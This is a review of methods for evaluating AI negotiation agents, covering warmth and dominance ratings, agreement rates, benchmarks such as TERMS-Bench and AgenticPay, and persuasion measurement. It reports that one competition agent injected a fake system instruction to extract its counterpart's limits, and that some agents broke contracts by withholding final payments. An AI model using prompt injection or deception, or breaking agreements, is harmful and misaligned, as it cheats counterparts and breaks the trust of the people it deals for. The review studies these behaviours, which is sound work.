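GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions once for how much it emphasised warmth and dominance, each on a scale from 0 to 100. In the prompt, warmth meant being friendly and showing empathy, and dominance meant being assertive, firm or forceful and advocating for one's own interests. The prompt also included a note that an agent could be high on both.

The judge saw only the instructions, so the outcome couldn't influence its scores. But the scores describe what an agent was supposed to do, and an agent may follow its instructions badly.

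To check the ratings, one of the researchers scored a random 20% of the instructions on the same scales. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.76 for dominance and 0.78 for warmth. Vaccaro and colleagues describe this as absolute agreement, but their figures match the formula for consistency. With two raters, that formula is (F − 1)/(F + 1), where F is the ratio of the variation between sets of instructions to the variation left after allowing for each rater's average. For dominance, F was 7.41, and 6.41/8.41 is 0.76. Adding 20 points to every score the judge gave would not change this result.

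This matters little for comparing agents. A larger concern is that the only human rater was one of the people running the study. A second rater from outside it would have made the check more convincing.

The judge's definition of dominance also covers bargaining tactics as well as manner. Its three examples of dominant instructions were how to set anchors (opening offers meant to pull the price one way), how to use an outside option, and how to answer counteroffers to one's own benefit. An agent can do all of these politely, so if agents with high dominance scores got better prices, the reason could be bold opening offers rather than a forceful tone.

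The entry called "Mr. Nice Guy" shows how hard it is to separate the two meanings of dominance. GPT-4.5 gave it 95 for warmth and 20 for dominance. Its instructions tell the agent to thank the other side constantly and sincerely, offer free help with a website, and promise a table seller some student customers before offering $0 for the table. That is a very aggressive opening offer, but the friendly wording seems to have had more effect on the dominance score.

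The transcripts only weakly support the idea that dominance scores capture a way of speaking. Agents with higher scores thanked their counterparts less and took longer to finish. They also used slightly more hedges such as "maybe" and "I think", which Vaccaro and colleagues had expected from less dominant agents. Warmth scores matched the language better, since warmer agents gave more thanks, asked more questions and used more positive words.

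#### What warmth and dominance did to the results

For the table and chair, the researchers measured the value an agent claimed in dollars, as the difference between the price and the agent's outside option. This is the numerator of surplus share. Failed negotiations counted as zero. The contracts covered several issues, so agents earned points instead, up to 3,500 for a deal and a fixed 500 for no deal.

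The table below shows how much more or less an agent gained, on average, when its score was 50 points higher. It uses coefficients from the researchers' regressions, which estimate the effect of each quality while holding the other constant. "No clear effect" means the estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Exercise | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, deals only |
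|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | +$6 | −$6 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Used chair | +$3 | no clear effect | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment contract | +112 points | −33 points | no clear effect | +28 points |
| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points | no clear effect | no clear effect |

For comparison, the average agent gained $37 in the table exercise, $28 in the chair exercise, 1,634 points in the employment exercise and 1,900 in the rental exercise.

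Warm agents did better overall in all four exercises. In three of them, they got less from the deals they closed but made up for it by closing more deals. The agreement rate averaged 68% for the chair, and the published coefficient implies that an agent 50 points warmer would have reached between 73% and 82%. The range is wide because the researchers rounded the coefficient to the nearest 0.01.

Dominant agents got better terms when they closed a deal over the chair or the employment contract, but there was no clear benefit in the other two exercises. Dominance also slightly reduced the total value that the two sides created in completed contract deals. In the rental exercise, a 50-point increase in dominance lowered that total by about 17 points out of roughly 5,500.

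In the 2025 manuscript's regressions, an agent's own dominance score had no clear effect on whether it reached a deal in any of the four exercises. Walsh writes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an MIT Sloan article about the study, that aggressive agents were more likely to cause an impasse, but the regressions don't show this for dominance.

When the researchers added the counterpart's scores to the analysis, a dominant counterpart did make a deal less likely in the table exercise, but not in the others. Every agent is also someone's counterpart, but this analysis counted each negotiation only once, so "agent" and "counterpart" may correspond to fixed roles. If so, the effect would apply only to dominant buyers or only to dominant sellers.

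Coldness explains the impasses better. Two agents both pushed hard for their own interests, but only one was friendly. MIT Sloan reports that the unfriendly one, "The Art of the Deal", was told to use "ruthless tactics" and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. The friendly one, "Therapist 2.0", was told to act as a therapist and build rapport, then use whatever it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It reached deals, claimed a lot of value and left its counterparts satisfied.

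Many entrants seem to have expected the opposite. Among the 157 people who entered both rounds, agents became less warm and more dominant on average after the entrants saw their preliminary results.

These effects only weakly predict the result of any single negotiation. Together, the two scores explained 1% or less of the variation in what agents gained, partly because a single result depends so much on the counterpart. Averages over hundreds of negotiations are more predictable.

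The study also can't establish that warmth caused the better results. Entrants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote friendly instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways. The overall winner, "NegoMate", owed much of its success to preparation. Its instructions had it analyse its role, rank the issues and decide when to walk away before it started talking. A researcher could isolate warmth by taking one set of instructions, changing only the friendliness, and running both versions against the same opponents.

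#### Whether the counterparts were satisfied

After each negotiation, the counterpart filled in the Subjective Value Inventory, a questionnaire about the outcome, the process, fairness and the relationship. The counterparts were also language models, so the researchers tested whether such answers resemble human ones. They used transcripts from an earlier study in which people had bargained with other people or with AI agents and then rated the experience. A separate model read each transcript and filled in the same questionnaire from the person's point of view, without seeing the person's answers. Over 228 cases, the correlation between the model's ratings and the human ratings was 0.576.

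That agreement is useful, but it means that the model's ratings account for only about a third of the variation in the human ones. Some of the agreement may also come from whether the parties reached a deal, which any reader would notice. Among the competition's agents, satisfaction depended on little else. The average rating after a deal was about 5.6 or 5.7 in every exercise, while the overall averages imply ratings of only about 2.3 to 3.4 when there was no deal.

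So Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that warm agents left their counterparts more satisfied mostly reflects the fact that warm agents closed more deals. Among completed deals, 50 more points of warmth raised satisfaction by about 0.02 at most. Correlating the human and model ratings for completed deals alone would be a harder test of whether the model can judge how people feel about being treated warmly.

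The researchers also let people bargain directly with the competition's agents. At the time of the 2025 manuscript, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations, or about eight for each of the 197 agents. The researchers estimated that they would need at least 100 per agent for a reliable ranking.

### Attempted and achieved control

An agent instructed to be dominant will likely try to control a negotiation. Whether it succeeds depends on how the counterpart responds.

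Researchers who study human conversation have long made this distinction. In 1975, the communication scholars Edna Rogers and Richard Farace published a scheme that classifies each message by how it responds to the previous one. In a "one-up" message, the speaker tries to take control, for example by giving an order or rejecting a proposal. In a "one-down" message, the speaker gives control to the other person, for example by agreeing or asking for guidance. In a "one-across" message, the speaker does neither.

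Later work with this scheme measured attempted control, called domineeringness, separately from achieved control, called dominance. Domineeringness is the share of a person's messages that are one-up. Dominance is the share of those one-up messages that the other person answers with a one-down message.

In a hypothetical example, two sellers each send ten messages. The first seller sends six one-up messages, such as "that's my final price", and the buyer gives way once, so the seller's domineeringness is 60% and its dominance is 17%. The second seller sends two one-up messages and the buyer gives way both times, so the seller's domineeringness is 20% and its dominance is 100%. A judge that reads only the sellers' messages would probably call the first seller more dominant.

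A judge model could apply this scheme to negotiation transcripts by classifying every message and pairing each one-up message with its reply. But a buyer can give way in conversation without giving way on price. It might answer "fair point, you know this market better than I do" and then repeat its offer of 850. A full record would therefore need to include the buyer's offers as well as its wording.

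An agent can also gain control without sounding forceful. "Inject+Voss" was one of the best agents in the MIT competition at claiming value. It sent its counterpart a fake system instruction to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, with a false assurance that the agent wouldn't see them. When the counterpart later proposed anything worse than it had revealed, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" The question is phrased as a request for help, and a judge of tone might well rate it as submissive, but the agent knew the counterpart's limit and was using it. Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction.

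A high success rate per attempt does not guarantee a good result either. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several leading language models and custom-built Bayesian agents, which use statistical estimates to choose their offers. In its multi-player trading games, the Bayesian agents gained the most surplus by making aggressive proposals that the other players often rejected. An agent can fail most of the time and still do well if it loses little from each rejection and can try again.

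A one-sided result doesn't require a forceful party. In the AgreeMate tests, passive buyers paired with passive sellers had the lowest reported fairness score. The tests used small models and only 30 listings, so the exact ranking may not hold, but a very uneven price is still only weak evidence of forceful behaviour.

Kim and colleagues present their dominance score as a sign of which side has more power, citing a 2005 article on power in negotiation by Peter Kim, Robin Pinkley and Alison Fragale. That article distinguishes several meanings of power. Potential power is a party's underlying ability to get what it wants, which depends largely on its alternatives. Perceived power is how much power the parties think each side has. Power tactics are what a party does to use or change its power, and realised power is what it gains. Price dominance is closest to realised power, while the MIT ratings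 are closer to power tactics.

The merchant study's score can't separate the contribution of a merchant's tactics to its realised power from that of the player's lack of alternatives. Findings about manner have the same problem. Jared Curhan, one of the MIT researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even with a rude counterpart.

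A seller's dominance score can depend heavily on the buyer's alternatives. In the earlier sale, the buyer would pay up to 950, perhaps because another shop charges that much. With a retail price of 1,000 and a target of 750, the highest dominance score the seller could reach with a sensible buyer is 0.80. If the other shop cuts its price to 800, that maximum drops to 0.20. A seller that then gets 780 has a dominance score of only 0.12, although it has captured 90% of the surplus.

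## Agreement rates and what they hide

The agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in a deal. Researchers differ on what counts as a deal, and some deals are worse than no deal.

### What counts as a deal

Language models negotiate with each other only through text, so the experimenter has to decide what counts as an agreement. Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used two definitions in *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*. Before each message, their agents wrote a private note listing the terms they would accept. The researchers recorded a "soft" agreement if the terms in the two agents' notes matched. A "hard" agreement also required both agents to send a fixed phrase announcing agreement.

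The models tested are old, but their results still show how much the definition of agreement matters. When Anthropic's Claude 2 negotiated with copies of itself, it reached a soft agreement in 61% of games and a hard one in only 26%. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the figures were 46% and 40%. Claude 2 had the highest agreement rate under the soft definition, and GPT-3.5 had the highest under the hard one. The hard rate partly measures whether a model follows the instruction to send the phrase.

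With more than two parties, the experimenter also has to decide how many of them must consent. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) uses a scenario in which six parties negotiate five issues in the construction of a sports facility, and two of the parties have a veto. Each party has a private score for every option and a minimum total it needs. Of the 720 possible packages of options, 21 satisfy at least five parties including both veto holders, and only 3 satisfy all six. One party proposes a package in each of up to 24 rounds. The software determines the result by comparing the last package with each party's minimum, so the parties don't have to accept it explicitly.

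The table shows three agreement rates for the same 500 negotiations between agents running on GPT-4.1. The last column, which is not from the study, gives the rate that 24 random proposals would produce, assuming a package is valid if it satisfies five parties and both veto holders.

| Definition | GPT-4.1 agents | Random proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Full: the last package satisfies all six parties | 0.37 | 0.004 |
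| Partial: the last package satisfies at least five, including both veto holders | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Latent: someone proposed a valid package at any point | 0.97 | 0.51 |

The latent rate is very lenient, since random proposals would reach about half. Still, the difference between 0.97 and 0.76 means that in about a fifth of the negotiations, someone proposed a workable package but the parties ended up with an unworkable one.

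The definition of agreement can also change which method scores higher. Konishi and colleagues tested a way of estimating the other parties' preferences from both their offers and their words. When all six agents used it, they reached full agreement in 62% of negotiations, compared with 56% for a method that used only the offers. The offers-only method had the higher rate of partial agreement, 92% against 89%.

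### When no deal is the right result

A high agreement rate is good only if there are terms both parties could accept. When no such bargaining zone exists, the right result is no deal. Zhu and colleagues point out that even a deal exactly at a party's reservation price may not be worth making, because it can bring risk and effort.

The ideal agreement rate depends on the mix of cases. If a third of them have no bargaining zone, a perfect pair of negotiators would agree in 66.7% of cases. But a pair that reached a deal in every case without a bargaining zone and in only half of the others would also agree in 66.7%. An evaluator can only tell these pairs apart by scoring the two kinds of case separately, which requires knowing both reservation prices.

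### TERMS-Bench

Zhang and colleagues built TERMS-Bench, released in May 2026, to do this. The agent bargains over a single price for up to ten rounds with a programmed counterpart. At the start, the software gives the counterpart a hidden type, made up of a reservation price, an urgency level from 0 to 1, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. The agent sees only the counterpart's prices and messages, while the evaluator knows the type and all the rules.

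With each new offer, the counterpart moves some fraction of the way from its last price to its limit. The fraction is larger if the counterpart is urgent or conciliatory, and smaller if the agent has just made a large concession. The counterpart never offers or accepts a price past its limit, and after a few rounds it may walk away if the agent's offer is past that limit. GPT-5.2 writes the messages that accompany these moves but can't change the moves.

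Each of the 13 models played the same 1,800 scenarios. Of these, 600 had a bargaining zone, 600 had a zone and a counterpart in more of a hurry, and 600 had no zone. The models were buyers in half of the scenarios and sellers in the rest, and they opened the bargaining half of the time.

#### Splitting surplus into two parts

For the 1,200 scenarios with a zone, the main score is surplus efficiency. This is the agent's average surplus share, with a failed negotiation counted as zero. Suppose that *A* out of *N* negotiations end in a deal. The failures add nothing to the total, so

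surplus efficiency = (sum of the shares in the *A* deals) / *N* = (*A* / *N*) × (sum of the shares in the *A* deals) / *A*

Multiplying the agreement rate by the average surplus share given agreement yields 0.993 × 0.699 = 0.694 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.999 × 0.523 = 0.522 for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro.

| Agent | Agreement rate | Surplus share given agreement | Surplus efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
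| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| Rule that concedes 10% per offer | 94.5% | 0.307 | 0.290 |

Doubao has the highest agreement rate of the 13 models but ranks twelfth in surplus efficiency. It closes almost every deal but gives away much more in each one than Claude does. GLM-5.1 gets the best terms when it closes, but it fails to close about one deal in twenty and comes second overall. Apart from GPT-4o-mini, every model agreed in at least 95% of these scenarios, so the agreement rate barely separates them. Their surplus efficiency ranges from 0.522 to 0.694.

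#### Scenarios without a zone

Of the 13 models, only Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus closed a deal in any of the 600 scenarios without a zone of possible agreement, and it did so once.

The test is forgiving, though, because the counterpart never breaks its own limit. A bad deal is possible only if the agent breaks its own. Many agents also didn't end the talks themselves. Agents recognised the problem and quit in 6% to 100% of these scenarios, depending on the model. In nearly all the others, the counterpart walked away or time ran out. Qwen3.6-Plus broke a hard rule, such as its own price limit, in 37 of the 600 scenarios. With a more flexible counterpart, more of those mistakes could have led to deals.

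#### Why agents fall short

Zhang and colleagues know the counterpart's rules, so they can calculate a near-optimal policy for bargaining with it. The best models earned about three quarters as much as this policy. To find out why they fell short, the researchers first gave some models the correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden type, based on everything it had done so far. They then revealed the type itself.

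Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities closed only 1% of its gap to the reference policy, but telling it the counterpart's actual type raised its performance above that policy's. Its main difficulty was therefore choosing actions under uncertainty. GPT-4o-mini gained little from either step. About 98% of its gap remained even after it was told the counterpart's exact limit, so it evidently failed to use the information effectively.

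Accurate guesses also didn't guarantee good deals. xAI's Grok 4.20 made the smallest errors in estimating the counterpart's type but ranked ninth in surplus efficiency. The stronger models' guesses didn't improve over the ten rounds, and some got worse. Ten of the 13 models did slightly worse against counterparts whose behaviour depended more on their hidden type, where a good guess should have been most useful. These differences were at most 0.029, and no single model's difference was statistically clear.

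Each model kept one bargaining style, such as opening high and holding firm, opening high and then conceding, or accepting early, whatever kind of counterpart it faced. GLM-5.1 had a tough style and held out for good prices when there was a zone of possible agreement, but it sometimes broke its own limit when there was none.

#### Did informative messages hurt?

All 13 models captured less surplus from counterparts whose messages reflected their stance than from counterparts that followed the same bargaining rules but wrote neutral messages. A conciliatory counterpart in the first group, for example, wrote warm messages. The loss ranged from 0.009 for GPT-5.4 to 0.072 for GPT-5.5 and was statistically clear for nine models. This is the most surprising result, because informative messages should help an agent that reads well. Zhang and colleagues conclude that warm messages lead agents to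 concede too much and that pressure makes them bargain badly.

The simple concession rules in the same study give a reason for doubt. These rules can't read messages, so wording can't affect them. Yet when the same comparison is applied to their published results, the rule that concedes 10% per offer loses 0.039 and the 1% rule loses 0.033, while the 30% rule loses only 0.002.

The likely reason is that the software drew stances, urgency and opening prices separately for each kind of counterpart, so the counterparts with informative messages may, by chance, have been harder to bargain with. All 13 models faced the same draws, so the drop across all of them is weaker evidence than it appears. Wording may still account for part of the loss, especially for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, which both lost 0.063. A cleaner test would run every scenario twice, once with informative messages and once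 with neutral ones.

#### The test with Amazon prices

Zhang and colleagues then replaced their invented prices with the price histories of 831 Amazon products and told the agents what each product was and what it usually cost. The permitted prices now covered a much wider range. The bargaining zone typically took up about a quarter of the permitted range in the original test but just over 1% with Amazon prices, so an agent that ignored the usual price would have had little chance of finding the zone.

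The 11 models' rankings in this test correlated at 0.90 with their original rankings. GPT-4o-mini came last both times by a wide margin, but the correlation is still 0.87 without it. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed first, while GLM-5.1 fell from second to fifth. The gap between strong and weak models also widened. Claude's surplus efficiency rose slightly to 0.710, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 0.189 to 0.086. No model closed a deal when there was no zone of possible agreement.

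The apparent disadvantage of informative messages shrank for all 11 models, typically by 0.040. The researchers attribute this to agents now relying more on the product's usual price and less on the counterpart's tone. The disadvantage would also be expected to shrink if unlucky draws had caused part of it originally.

#### Limits of the simulation

The Amazon test changed the prices but kept the same counterpart, so it doesn't show how the models would rank against human counterparts. The counterpart's rules draw on research about human bargaining, but the researchers did not fit them to human behaviour. No argument can persuade it, and it never walks away from an offer it could accept. The agent also faces no penalty for delay until the last round. All this favours patient agents. Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 had the longest negotiations on average and took the top three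 places.

The reference policy is likewise optimal only for this simulator. It assumes the counterpart's exact rules and approximates prices and types on a grid. Claude Opus 4.7 outperformed it after the researchers revealed the counterpart's type, so it isn't an upper limit. An agent that earns 75% as much as this policy doesn't necessarily earn 75% of what a skilled human negotiator would.

### High agreement with poor deals

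TERMS-Bench involves only a price. When a contract has several terms, the parties can agree and still miss much of what they could have gained together. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticPay, a test suite with 160 tasks that involve such contracts. An apartment rental, for example, covers the rent, the length of the lease and the utilities. The two sides reach a deal only if they propose identical contracts.

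The five models tested ran out of time in only 0.6% to 8.2% of tasks, but their contracts captured an average of only 57% to 67% of the largest possible joint surplus. At most 8.9% of any model's contracts were both efficient and fair, meaning that they came within about 5% of the maximum and divided the surplus reasonably evenly. The fairness standard was lenient, since a contract that achieved the full surplus could split it as unevenly as about 72% to 28%.

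A low timeout rate doesn't mean that the deals were acceptable to both sides. The open model InternVL3-38B timed out in 8.2% of tasks, and its agreed contracts achieved 57% of the possible surplus. If timeouts had been its only failures, its average over all tasks would have been about 52%, but the reported average is 29%. The reported average counts a contract as zero if it leaves either side worse off than no deal, so InternVL3-38B probably agreed to many such contracts.

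AgenticPay's overall score also shows how a reward for closing can affect a ranking. If *t* is the round in which the parties agree, and *b* and *s* are the buyer's and seller's gains as fractions of the largest possible joint surplus, the score for a valid deal is

score = 0.99^(*t* − 1) × (20 + 320 × *b* × *s*)

A perfectly efficient and equal deal in the first round scores 100, while a deal that gives everything to one side still scores 20. GPT-5.4 scored 35.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 34.8. GPT-5.4 scored higher because it closed more deals in fewer rounds, but Claude achieved slightly more joint surplus over all tasks (0.43 against 0.41), even with failures counted as zero.

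#### Contracts that lose money

Contracts that run for several weeks add another problem, because the parties have to judge what they can deliver. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate catering contracts under which a supplier delivers dishes over several weeks for scheduled payments. In the harder versions, ingredient prices change, food spoils, and some shipments get lost. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol, in all nine pairings of supplier and customer.

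Of 162 negotiations, 159 (98.1%) ended in agreement. The researchers then calculated what each contract was worth if each side kept to it as long as the other did. By this measure, 15.1% of the contracts left a party worse off than no deal. For almost a quarter of all the contracts, the chance that the parties could fulfil them was below 95%.

Uncertainty was the main reason contracts failed to benefit both sides. In four of the six versions of the task, every pairing produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. In one version with high uncertainty, only three of the nine pairings did. A simple program that gradually lowered its demands could still find contracts that benefited both sides, even though each side kept its information private. The models also left out fallback terms, such as a smaller payment after a short delivery, unless instructed to include them. Some accepted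 a final contract that was worse than an offer they had passed over earlier in the negotiation.

Agreement rates also don't measure whether agents keep their agreements. Sajja and colleagues gave the models 180 ready-made contracts to carry out with a cooperative partner. As customers, agents running on GPT-5.6-Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. As suppliers, the three models did so in 16% to 42% of games. Telling the agents not to break the contract, or that the parties would deal with each other again, greatly reduced these rates but also lowered the agents' profits.

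#### The cost of taking too long

A slow deal also raises the agreement rate as much as a fast one. Liang and Xu compared their supply-contract agents with a benchmark in which both sides bargain as game theory predicts. When delay carried no penalty, the agents captured 95.4% of the largest possible surplus. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for the benchmark. When the researchers made the surplus shrink with each round, the agents lost 21% to 34% of the total to delay, depending on how patient the parties were.

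The strongest models took more rounds on average than the weakest (3.25 versus 2.75), but they also captured more of the undiscounted surplus (98.9% versus 91.0%). The extra rounds may have helped them find better contracts. Whether they were worth it depends on how much a day of delay costs the firm.

### Averaging only the deals that closed

The average price of an agent's completed deals can be a misleading measure of how good its prices are, because the agent's own behaviour affects which deals close (a selection effect).

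Suppose two sellers each meet five eager buyers and five reluctant ones. Seller A takes 70% of the surplus from each eager buyer and 30% from each reluctant one. Seller B takes 65% from each eager buyer and makes no deal with the reluctant ones.

| | Eager buyers | Reluctant buyers | Average over deals | Average over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller A | 70% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Seller B | 65% | no deal | 65% | 32.5% |

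Seller B does worse with both kinds of buyer, but its average over completed deals is 15 points higher because it lost all the difficult sales. This bias is strongest for an agent that demands a lot, since it tends to reach deals only with the easiest counterparts.

GPT-4o-mini's results in TERMS-Bench show a similar reversal. In completed deals, its average share was 0.363, compared with 0.307 for the rule that concedes 10% per offer. Across all scenarios with a zone of possible agreement, the rule did better, averaging 0.290 against 0.189, because GPT-4o-mini failed to close almost half of the deals. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in a version of the test measured in dollars, where merchants resell what they buy. The weakest agents had similar profit margins on completed deals, at about 26%, but the agents differed greatly in how much of the available profit they missed. GPT-4o-mini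 missed 80% of it, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed 29%.

The selection effect can also hide good performance. In the MIT competition, warm agents gained more overall, but looking only at completed deals would have made warmth seem like a disadvantage.

Counting failures as zero, as surplus efficiency does, corrects the estimate of what an agent earns. It also helps with comparisons between copies of one model, so Davidson and colleagues report payoffs both with and without failed games. When Google's chat-bison bargained with itself over a single issue, its average payoff was 0.50 in games that ended in agreement. It would have been 0.50 regardless of the model's skill, because the same model was on both sides and the two payoffs had to add up to 1. Over all games, its average was only 0.18, because it reached a soft agreement in 35% of them.

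Scoring a failed negotiation as zero is correct only if the agent's reservation price already reflects its outside option. An evaluator who uses the seller's production cost instead will count it as a loss when the seller sensibly refuses a price below what it could get elsewhere.

Neither average shows what terms the agent would have got if the failed negotiations had closed, and the data can only set limits on them. GPT-4o-mini failed to reach a deal in 47.8% of scenarios with a zone of possible agreement. Its average share would have been 0.189 if it had got none of the surplus in those scenarios and 0.667 if it had got all of it. For Claude Opus 4.6, which failed in only 0.7%, the range is 0.694 to 0.701.

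A fairer comparison of two agents' terms uses only the scenarios in which both reached a deal. TERMS-Bench allows this because every model faces the same scenarios. In the example above, only the eager buyers would remain, and seller A leads there by 70% to 65%. The evaluator would still need the agreement rates to see that only seller A can sell to the reluctant buyers.

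## Measuring how far the counterpart moves

Actual persuasion, the change that a message causes in a counterpart's belief, offer or decision, is a difference between two conditions:

actual persuasion = average response after the message − average response without it (or after a neutral message)

The second average is harder to estimate. In any one negotiation the agent either sends the message or doesn't, so researchers can't observe both results. They have to estimate the missing one from a control condition, made up of other negotiations that are as similar as possible.

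A before-and-after comparison isn't enough to measure persuasion, because buyers tend to raise their bids from round to round whatever the seller writes, and models can change their stated views when nobody is arguing with them. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models about political questions, had them read long documents (many with a political slant) or research a topic, and asked again. Although no one was trying to persuade the models, between 1.7% and 27.2% of their stated views changed, depending on the model and the task.

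The same study gives a reason to record what a counterpart does as well as what it says. After ten rounds with a model that argued from facts and evidence, GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its stated views on moral and safety questions but only 43.3% of its choices in related tasks.

A neutral condition also shows which group in a comparison changed. In one experiment in *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), agents were told before a web task that they believed a claim, disbelieved it or had no view on it. Believing agents performed 5.9 web actions on average, while disbelieving and neutral agents both performed 7.3, so belief reduced activity and disbelief had little effect.

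### Holding the offer fixed

A test of wording has to hold the price still. A researcher could do this as follows.

1. Stop a negotiation just before the agent's turn, and save everything the counterpart has seen, including its instructions, its reservation price and all earlier offers.
2. Choose the agent's next price and use it in every version of the message.
3. Write the versions. One might contain only the price, another might add neutral remarks, and a third might argue for the price. None should add anything of value, such as free delivery, because that would change the offer.
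4. Have the counterpart answer each version a few hundred times, starting from the saved point each time, since its answers will vary.
5. Record whether each answer accepts, makes a new bid or ends the talks, and how far any new bid is from the previous one.
6. Subtract the average concession after the neutral version from the average after the persuasive one.
7. Repeat all this with many saved negotiations. Thousands of answers from one saved point give a precise result for that point only.

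Here is an example with invented numbers. The rice buyer last bid $1.30, and the seller now asks for $1.80. Each version gets 200 answers. The last column counts an acceptance as a concession of 50 cents and a walkout as no concession.

| Message sent with the $1.80 price | Accepts | New bid (average) | Walks out | Average concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price only | 10 | 180 ($1.38) | 10 | 9.7 cents |
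| Neutral remarks | 10 | 180 ($1.40) | 10 | 11.5 cents |
| Argument for the price | 30 | 150 ($1.42) | 20 | 16.5 cents |

The buyer concedes 16.5 cents after the argument and 11.5 cents after neutral remarks, so the argument itself adds 5 cents. A before-and-after comparison would attribute all 16.5 cents to the argument. The argument also doubles the number of walkouts, so the seller may be no better off.

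The measured effect also depends on the control. The argument is worth 5 cents compared with the neutral version but 6.8 cents compared with the bare price, because pleasant remarks have a small effect of their own. If the argument mentions a fact that the neutral version leaves out, such as a rival buyer, the 5 cents include the value of that fact. A researcher interested only in style would put the same facts in every version.

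The researcher can score agents instead of messages by giving every agent the same saved negotiations and prices and letting it write only the words. This test misses slow effects, such as trust that helps the agent three rounds later. Continuing the negotiations from each version would capture those effects, but the prices would then differ again.

The message-removal experiments described earlier are looser tests. Liang and Xu removed the messages from whole negotiations, as did Miceli-Barone and colleagues, so both sides could then bid differently. TERMS-Bench fixes the price before each message is worded, but only for the simulated counterpart, so it tests how an agent reads the counterpart's messages rather than how it persuades.

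Removing messages can still reveal how much a buyer relies on them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tried it on the small models they had trained for profit. One trained buyer, facing a seller that didn't know its limit, got prices 22% of the bargaining zone below the midpoint with messages, but only 1% below without them. A buyer trained with a slightly different method got 15% below either way, so training for profit doesn't always produce a buyer that relies on words.

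When the buyer didn't know the seller's limit, the more aggressive trained seller got almost the same average price with and without messages, but its agreement rate fell from 76% to 30% without them. Its messages seem to have made buyers more likely to accept harsh prices. The price comparison is weak, though, because it covers only the deals that closed.

### Persuade Me If You Can

*Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) measures changes in a listener's stated opinion instead of its bids. One model, the persuadee, reads a claim, for example that shops should be free to sell lab-grown meat. It replies with a message and a score from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support). Another model, the persuader, then argues for the claim, whatever its own view.

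In the short version, the persuader sends one message. In the long version, it sends up to four, and the persuadee gives a new score with each reply. The exchange stops early if the score reaches 5. In both versions, the persuadee then gives a final opinion and score.

The researchers divide the change in the score by the largest change possible in that direction:

- if the score rises or stays the same: (final − first) / (5 − first)
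- if the score falls: (final − first) / (first − 1)

A persuadee that moves from 2 to 4 gets 2/3, or 0.67, and one that moves from 2 to 1 gets −1. If the first score is 5, the second formula applies.

A model's average result as persuader is its effectiveness, and its average as persuadee is its susceptibility. Pairing every persuader with every persuadee lets the researchers distinguish a strong persuader from one that had easily persuaded counterparts. They used 961 debatable claims and 817 false answers to factual questions. In the long conversations, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o were the most effective persuaders, about 30% more effective than Claude 3 Haiku. These models date from 2024, so the method is now more interesting than the ranking.

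The models ranked in much the same order as persuaders on debatable and false claims, but their susceptibility to persuasion depended more on the type of claim. GPT-4o was easy to persuade on debatable claims but more than 50% harder to persuade than Llama-3.3-70B on false ones.

#### What the score leaves out

The score compares a persuadee's answer with its own earlier answer, not with that of a persuadee that heard no argument, so it can include changes unrelated to persuasion.

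The division makes this worse. Suppose a persuadee's score is equally likely to rise or fall by one point without any argument. If it starts at 4, a rise counts as +1 and a fall as −0.33, so the average is +0.33. If it starts at 2, the average is −0.33. Bozdag and colleagues report that first scores on debatable claims cluster at 2 and 4, where this distortion is large.

The researchers also tested the stability of the first scores by asking each persuadee model for its view five more times. Four of the five models gave nearly the same answer each time, but their most common answer matched the first score from the conversation in only 57% to 75% of cases, with an average gap of 0.31 to 0.51 points. Since the repeated answers hardly varied, the mismatch probably comes from a difference in how the researchers posed the question. For the fifth model, Llama-3.1-8B, the match was 16% and the average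 gap was 1.13 points.

Any drift that would have happened anyway should largely cancel out when a researcher compares persuaders, because for each claim, every persuader facing a given persuadee starts from the same recorded message and score. It doesn't cancel out when the researcher compares the susceptibility of different persuadees.

#### How the human check came out

Twelve graduate students read 125 of the conversations and scored the persuadee's position in each of the 591 persuadee messages. When grouped as agree, neutral or disagree, the students' scores matched the persuadee's own in 76% of cases, with a kappa of 0.63. On the five-point scale, the students' scores differed from the persuadee's by an average of 0.51 points.

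This is decent evidence that a persuadee's score matches what it wrote, but it can't show that the persuader caused the change or that simulated listeners react as people do.

In one mismatch, from a conversation about the claim that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach, the persuadee, Llama-3.3-70B, reported complete support but wrote only that the claim could be a useful joke for teaching children about nutrition. It had started scoring a different claim. For false claims, average agreement also dropped when the researchers restated the claim and asked for a final opinion, which is a good reason to use the final score.

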